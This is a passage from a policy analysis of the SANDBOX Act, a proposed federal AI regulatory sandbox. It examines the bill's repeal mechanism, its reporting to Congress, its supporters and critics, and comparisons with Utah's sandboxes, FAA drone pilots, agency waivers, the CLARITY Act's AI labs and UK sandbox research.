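Cruz's bill would reach much further than the Congressional Review Act because it could apply to rules that companies have followed for decades. The older act normally cannot, since a member has to introduce a resolution within 60 days after Congress receives the rule, not counting long adjournments. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2018) notes an exception for rules that agencies never submitted. Kraus also points out that Cruz's bill would let Congress make precise adjustments. Congress could, for example, allow lenders to give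 approximate explanations for refusals without abolishing the rest of Regulation B.

Presidents usually veto attempts to cancel their own administration's rules, so in most years a resolution under the Congressional Review Act effectively needs a two-thirds majority. Congress had cancelled only 20 rules under the act by November 2021, 16 of them in 2017 and 2018, after Trump had replaced Obama. Under the SANDBOX Act, the president's own science office would choose the rules, so the president would normally want to sign the resolution, and the procedure could be useful every year.

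Repeal under Cruz's bill would, however, be easier to reverse. A later administration could reissue the same rule through the usual process if it still had the statutory power. If a statute required the rule, the agency would still have to write one. Even under the Congressional Review Act, which restricts replacements, agencies had reissued two cancelled rules by 2021, both required by statute. Like a waiver, repeal would also leave the lender bound by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

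The older act might occasionally let Congress cancel a waiver without a Senate filibuster, though the president could still veto the resolution. The act does not cover rules aimed at particular parties, so it probably could not be used against a waiver for a single company. It might apply if the Director submitted an application that led to a waiver open to any qualifying company, because that waiver would look more like an ordinary rule.

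### What Congress would learn from the sandbox

The Senate Commerce Committee argues that regular reports on waivers would help Congress make better decisions about AI rules. This is reasonable, because companies and agencies often disagree about what would happen without a rule, and a trial can provide evidence. The special message would also show Congress which waivers agencies had refused and why. If a transport rule made sense only for a vehicle with a human driver, Congress could rewrite it without waiting for the agency.

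Most of the evidence would come from the companies themselves. Each company would report:

- how many consumers took part or received the product;
- the likely risks and how it was reducing them;
- any risks that it had not foreseen;
- any adverse incidents and what it had done to repair the harm;
- the benefits of the waiver, with studies, surveys or financial figures where it had them.

For a two-year waiver, the first report would be due after 40 days, the second after about 13 months and the last after about 23 months. The Director could therefore recommend repealing a rule when the only report on its waiver covered less than six weeks.

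The Director would also send Congress an annual report, separate from the special message. It would name the companies with waivers, list the waived rules, give the numbers of applications, approvals and affected consumers, and describe the benefits and harms to the public. It would also have to include all related materials from applicants, agencies and the Director. This requirement is valuable because congressional staff could read an agency's objections in full instead of relying on the Director's summary. The special message would appear in the Congressional Record, but the public might otherwise see less than Congress, because the bill does not require OSTP to publish the annual report and companies would not have to disclose trade secrets publicly.

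None of this is an independent evaluation. The bill does not require a comparison with similar companies that kept following the rule. It invites companies to measure a waiver's benefits but does not ask for equivalent measurements of harm. The Director could inspect companies' records but would not have to. Consumers could complain to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, but neither the annual report nor the special message would have to include the number who did.

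In the lender's case, the benefits would be much easier to see than the harm. The lender could show that it had approved more loans with fewer defaults, but it would have trouble counting the people it had wrongly refused, and might not look for them. Rejected applicants might not even count as consumers "receiving" the product.

Public Citizen warns that the bill would pressure Congress to remove safeguards permanently. Congress could ignore the special message, but some pressure seems likely. A company that had built its business around a waiver would have a strong reason to lobby for repeal before the waiver expired. Its competitors might join in, since repeal would free them from the rule too.

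Even an honest and careful trial might not justify repeal. A company in the sandbox would normally have agreed to terms that reduced the risks of its waiver, and it would have to report harmful incidents. If Congress repealed the rule, companies could operate without following it or those terms. A successful trial would therefore be better evidence for adding the terms to the rule than for repealing it. The Director could recommend such an amendment, but the bill does not require the Director to consider one before recommending repeal.

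## How the bill compares with other sandboxes and waiver powers

Supporters of the SANDBOX Act present it as a federal version of programmes that already work elsewhere. The Senate Commerce Committee notes that more than fifty countries have sandboxes for financial technology, and it cites Utah's sandboxes for legal services (2020) and for all industries (2021). Critics think Cruz is using the name for a general power to deregulate. Most parts of the bill have a precedent, but the closest programmes are much smaller or leave the decision to the agency responsible for the rule.

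| Programme | Who decides | What it can lift | How long | Public input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's general sandbox | State relief office; agencies had a veto at first | State laws and rules | One year, plus one more | Advisory committee, complaints |
| Federal drone pilot, 2017–2020 | Federal Aviation Administration | Aviation rules | Three-year programme | Local governments led the projects |
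| Workplace safety variances | Labor Department | Safety standards | Can be permanent | Workers get notice and can seek a hearing |
| AI Innovation Labs (proposed) | The company's financial regulator | Financial regulations | At least a year, no maximum | Comment on general procedures only |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Agency, but OSTP can overrule it | Nearly any federal agency rule | Two years, renewable up to ten | Comment on general risk criteria only |

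### Supporters and opponents

Most of the bill's supporters are technology companies, trade groups and free-market organisations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework* quotes more than twenty of them, including Meta, Arm and Dell. Some are less committed than the title suggests. Microsoft says only that it looks forward to working with the committee on the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce says it appreciates that Cruz recognises the value sandboxes can have.

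The bill's strongest supporters describe it much as its critics do. The Abundance Institute likes that it "flips the burden onto regulators and creates real pathways for permanent reforms." Americans for Tax Reform expects a list of "every dumb rule standing in the way" and compares the bill to rescissions, the procedure by which Congress cancels spending. Meta praises its broad scope. Alliance for the Future hopes it will help avoid a patchwork of state laws, but that seems mistaken because the bill has no clause preempting state law.

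The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* makes a more careful case, arguing that agencies rarely revisit old rules. It cites a 2017 Deloitte survey in which 68 percent of federal regulations had never been updated and 17 percent only once. These figures don't show how many rules are obsolete, because a rule can go unchanged for decades and still work. R Street argues more convincingly that governments should learn by trial and error. It quotes Phil Weiser, later Colorado's attorney general, who wanted agencies to run experiments that legislatures could assess before deciding whether to "embrace, revise, reject, or merely tolerate" them. That is a good description of what a sandbox should do, though the bill's yearly message to Congress leans towards repeal.

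The main argument in the Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* is political. Permanent deregulation is often unpopular, so agencies may be more willing to try a temporary version for one product. Reason's example is an AI device that reads heart images and could improve with every patient, but may need approval from the Food and Drug Administration for minor changes. Congress dealt with part of this problem in 2022, when it let the agency approve a device together with a plan for later changes. The difficulty is real, but Congress can address a problem like this without a general waiver programme.

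Most of the bill's opponents are public-interest groups, dozens of which wrote to congressional leaders against it on 9 December 2025. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Joint Letter to Congress Opposing the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750)* summarises their complaint that the bill would put corporate deregulatory goals ahead of the public interest. The Center for American Progress calls the bill's mechanism unprecedented, but James Goodwin, the Center for Progressive Reform's policy director, disagrees. He writes in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that the bill is "hardly on the vanguard" and follows a pattern of favours to individual companies that the Trump administration had already set.

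### Utah's two programmes

Utah's general sandbox has had very few participants. In its first year it received seven applications and admitted two companies, according to Ishihara's *Office of Regulatory Relief Annual Report* (2022). Homie Title got a waiver of a law requiring title insurers to earn at least 30 percent of their business from unaffiliated sources. TowPro, which makes software for dispatching tow trucks, got relief from limits on fees.

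Homie Title completed 1,202 closings in about seven months and estimated that it had saved customers about $12 million, or $10,000 per closing. The Utah Office of Regulatory Relief now puts the savings at over $13 million. A buyer would be unlikely to save $10,000 on title insurance alone, and the company's offer was also meant to reduce commissions, so the waiver may explain only part of the savings. The estimate also cannot show whether the 30 percent rule had been protecting anyone. For TowPro, the office counts more than 650 tows through the company's application.

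Two years later the sandbox had no participants. The *Utah Office of Regulatory Relief Annual Report* (Ishihara, 2025) lists eight applications and no approvals in the 2024 fiscal year. The office had no data on consumers and recommended no changes to the law. By September 2025 two companies had completed the programme and more than 20 others had received help, according to Citizen Portal's *Utah's Regulatory Sandbox Update Highlights Successes and Future Innovations* (2025), an AI-written summary of a legislative meeting.

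Some of that help was useful. A few applicants turned out not to need a waiver, and the office sent them to the agency that could solve their problem. Another applicant, a wedding venue, did not want to pay for widening a road. The office found that several cars had crashed there and concluded that a waiver would endanger drivers, and the venue withdrew. This case supports involving the agency that knows the rule, here the state transport department.

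The low numbers may also reflect the agencies' veto power. The Libertas Institute complained in *HB 91* that state regulators could veto an application even when the sandbox's director and advisory committee both supported it, and it reports that the main amendment in 2024 dealt with this power. Cruz's override would address the same problem, so supporters can argue that he learned from Utah. But the known refusals do not look like obstruction. One rejected applicant was a cryptocurrency company that wanted a waiver so that it could become regulated, and another wanted to sell unregulated life insurance.

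Federal law was an obstacle for three of the eight applicants in 2024, which gives some support to the idea of a federal sandbox. But none of the three was selling AI, and at least one faced a statute that Cruz's bill could not waive. A personal injury law firm had a similar problem in 2022. Utah's legal sandbox had approved the firm's business model, but the firm's payments to partners might still have counted as kickbacks under state criminal law. The general sandbox turned the firm down, and the sandbox's advisory committee suggested asking the attorney general for limited immunity.

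Utah's AI programme is separate from its general sandbox, although Reason attributes the AI programme's first project to the general sandbox. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes "regulatory mitigation agreements" with companies and the relevant state agencies. These agreements don't have to suspend any rule. According to the National Law Review, they can set terms for compensating users, limit fines and give a company time to correct a violation.

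The first agreement, in December 2024, was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company had to pass severe cases to trusted adults, and it had 30 days to fix the problem if the app strayed into conversations that require a therapist's licence. ElizaChat's chief executive told Reason that the agreement let the company explore products "without fear of regulatory risk."

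Under a later agreement, Utah became the first state to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor, in a pilot with the company Doctronic. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the state's medical board wanted the pilot halted. In October the state approved three more health pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The hospital systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). So the AI programme has attracted far more interest than the general one, but it has expanded over the objections of medical specialists, which is what critics fear would happen under Cruz's bill.

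The most important result of Utah's AI sandbox so far is a draft law. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes how officials watch the trials to find out where the state might need more regulation. On 24 November 2026, the state's AI office published draft rules for clinical AI, for the legislature's 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft separates systems that assist a clinician from those that act first, and defines what counts as a meaningful review. A company whose system acted on its own would be held responsible as a healthcare provider and could not escape malpractice claims. Utah has used its sandbox to draft new rules, whereas the SANDBOX Act mainly fast-tracks the removal of existing ones.

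### The federal drone trials

At the September 2025 hearing, Kratsios cited the federal government's drone trials as an example. The main programme began in October 2017, when Trump told the Department of Transportation to set up a three-year pilot. In 2018 the department chose ten state, local and tribal governments, which worked with companies on deliveries, inspections and other flights that ordinary drone rules restricted. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used its existing waiver and exemption powers to decide what each project could do.

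In January 2021, after the pilot program, the FAA published a rule that let drone operators fly at night, and over people in some circumstances, without asking for a waiver each time. It replaced the restrictions with standards, such as requiring lights visible from three miles away. The pilot program cannot be the only reason for the change, because the FAA had proposed the rule in early 2019, less than a year after the department chose the sites.

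Progress on longer flights was much slower. Companies need to fly drones beyond the operator's sight to make deliveries worthwhile, and the pilot program tested such flights. The FAA did not propose a general rule for them until August 2025, almost five years after the program ended. Cruz could fairly use this as evidence that agencies need pressure to act. But the program is a poor model for his bill because it covered one technology and one agency, the White House had no formal power to overrule the FAA, and local governments had a say in what flew over their residents.

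### Waivers that agencies already grant

Federal agencies have granted waivers for decades. Goodwin gives the Environmental Protection Agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Federal Railroad Administration as examples. He argues that their waiver powers are safer than the bill's because the agency head decides, the process is more open, and the public has a chance to comment.

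These waiver powers also set stricter tests than the bill does. An employer who wants a permanent variance from an OSHA standard has to prove that its own method would keep workers as safe as the standard would. The railroad agency can waive a rule only if doing so is in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety, and it has to publish its reasons. The SANDBOX Act would let an agency weigh safety risks against benefits, including a company's efficiency, so a product could qualify even if it was somewhat more dangerous than the rule allowed.

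When each field has its own test, an AI product that falls under the rules of three agencies might need three different waivers, and some agencies may have no suitable waiver power. A single application to OSTP would be simpler, but Congress could create a common application form without letting OSTP overrule the agencies.

Goodwin's main worry is favouritism. He calls the bill part of "OIRA 2.0," after the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews agencies' rules. That office mostly gives relief to whole industries, so companies have a reason to lobby together. Waivers for single companies would let a president reward friends. A business might donate to a presidential library and expect a waiver in return. Companies might also seek waivers to gain an advantage over competitors.

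This has some basis in recent events. The Clean Air Act lets the president temporarily exempt facilities from toxic pollution standards if the technology to meet them is unavailable and national security requires the exemption. Goodwin says Trump officials invited exemption requests and set up an email address to receive them. Trump also exempted Pfizer from a tariff on imported drugs after the company agreed to lower some of its prices.

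The Clean Air Act example also weakens Goodwin's contrast between old and new waivers, since Congress wrote that power too and gave it to the president. Goodwin concedes that leaving decisions to agency heads offers less protection if the president controls everything they do. His argument is strongest against waivers that a company requests for itself. Any qualifying company could use a waiver requested by the OSTP Director, which would leave less room for favours. Cruz could answer much of the objection by opening every waiver to competitors on the same terms and publishing applications for comment.

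### The CLARITY Act's AI Innovation Labs

The provision most similar to Cruz's bill that has reached the Senate floor is Section 10509 of the Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (CLARITY Act), a cryptocurrency bill. It would have six financial agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the CFPB, set up "AI Innovation Labs." Senate Republicans added the labs in the version they released on 22 July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026).

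A company would apply to its own regulator to test a product that makes "substantial use" of AI. It would identify the regulation that hinders the project and propose another way to comply. It would also have to propose an end date and limits on the project's size and growth, and explain why the project would not endanger the financial system or national security. Like the SANDBOX Act, the section would let agencies waive regulations but not statutes.

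Our online lender could ask the CFPB to let it give rejected applicants approximate reasons. The CFPB would have to approve the request if the lender showed that it "more likely than not" met the requirements. A bank would probably need approval from both its own regulator and the CFPB, because the CFPB wrote the rule. Neither company could appeal to the White House.

Silence would matter more than under Cruz's bill. The regulator would have 120 days to decide and could take another 120. If it still had not decided by then, the application would take effect automatically, presumably on the company's own proposed terms. Under the SANDBOX Act the Director would only presume that the agency had no objection, and the company would still need a signed agreement. (The text has a gap here: automatic approval comes only after an extension, so an agency that missed the first deadline without extending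 it would apparently not trigger it.)

The labs have a better safeguard for emergencies, because a regulator could ask a court to stop a project that posed an immediate danger to consumers, even if the company had kept to its terms. The regulator could also still act against fraud and unsafe practices. But the public could not comment on individual applications, and the agencies' annual reports could not name the companies taking part, so a rejected borrower might have no way to learn that the lender was in a trial.

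On 31 July 2026, 78 organisations wrote to Senate leaders to oppose the labs. In Americans for Financial Reform's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (2026), they warned that AI lending systems tend to amplify discrimination, that automated fraud detection could freeze people's accounts unjustly, and that banks might use AI to understate their own risks. They also called the threshold for approval "woefully low." This seems right, since a company could satisfy the public-benefit test by improving access to a product and the efficiency test by improving its own operations. But the letter also claims that companies could get waivers from civil rights laws, while the bill allows waivers only from the regulations that implement those laws.

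According to the text, the sponsors want to let companies experiment without "unnecessary or unduly burdensome regulation." Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm with financial clients, thinks the section could help banks test AI compliance tools as well as new products, while keeping safeguards against money laundering and financial instability.

The same bill contains a much more cautious sandbox. Section 10501 would let the two federal market regulators exempt small companies from parts of securities and commodities law, including statutes. A company could have at most 25 employees and $10 million in annual revenue, and could handle no more than $20 million of customers' money. Each regulator could approve 20 projects a year. Companies would have to publish their applications, apart from confidential details, and leave after two years, or three if they were making progress towards a permanent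 legal footing. The power to waive statutes goes further than the waiver power in Cruz's bill, but the limits on size, which the SANDBOX Act lacks, would restrict the damage a failed experiment could do.

Neither sandbox is close to becoming law. On 15 September 2026 the Senate rejected, by 50 votes to 49, a motion to end debate on taking up the CLARITY Act, and senators never voted on the bill itself (EconoTimes, *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms*, 2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology and its allies had urged senators to oppose the labs in that vote, but the result is weak evidence of what senators think of the labs. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned that the bill's ethics rules, which restrict officials from issuing digital assets, might remain one of the biggest hurdles. Like Cruz's bill, the CLARITY Act lapses in January unless Congress passes it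 first.

### What studies have measured

The best numbers come from Britain's financial sandbox. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, studied whether taking part helped companies raise money. It compared participants with similar companies that never entered, and early cohorts with later ones. After entry, participants raised about 15 percent more capital than companies outside, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 percent.

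Because the regulator had selected both cohorts, the difference between them is less likely to come from the sandbox simply picking better companies, although the strongest applicants may have entered first. The paper suggests two explanations for the effect: investors learned more about companies that the regulator had examined, and the companies faced lower regulatory costs or less uncertainty. If the first matters most, the SANDBOX Act might have a smaller effect, since investors would learn little from a waiver that a company got because an agency failed to answer.

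The study measured funding, not whether customers were better off. A lender could attract investors because a waiver let it do something profitable and harmful. Most British participants also ran short tests with limited numbers of customers, under a regulator that specialised in finance, and got nothing like a ten-year exemption.

Reason, which supports the bill, acknowledges that public reports on sandboxes rarely cover whether the products or companies succeed in the long term. Its standout example is Zilch, a British company that offers shoppers short-term credit and says the sandbox helped it through complex rules. Zilch's account is evidence that a sandbox can help a company. To find out whether the sandbox helped borrowers, researchers would have to follow them long enough to see who fell into debt, and compare them with customers of lenders that had no special treatment.
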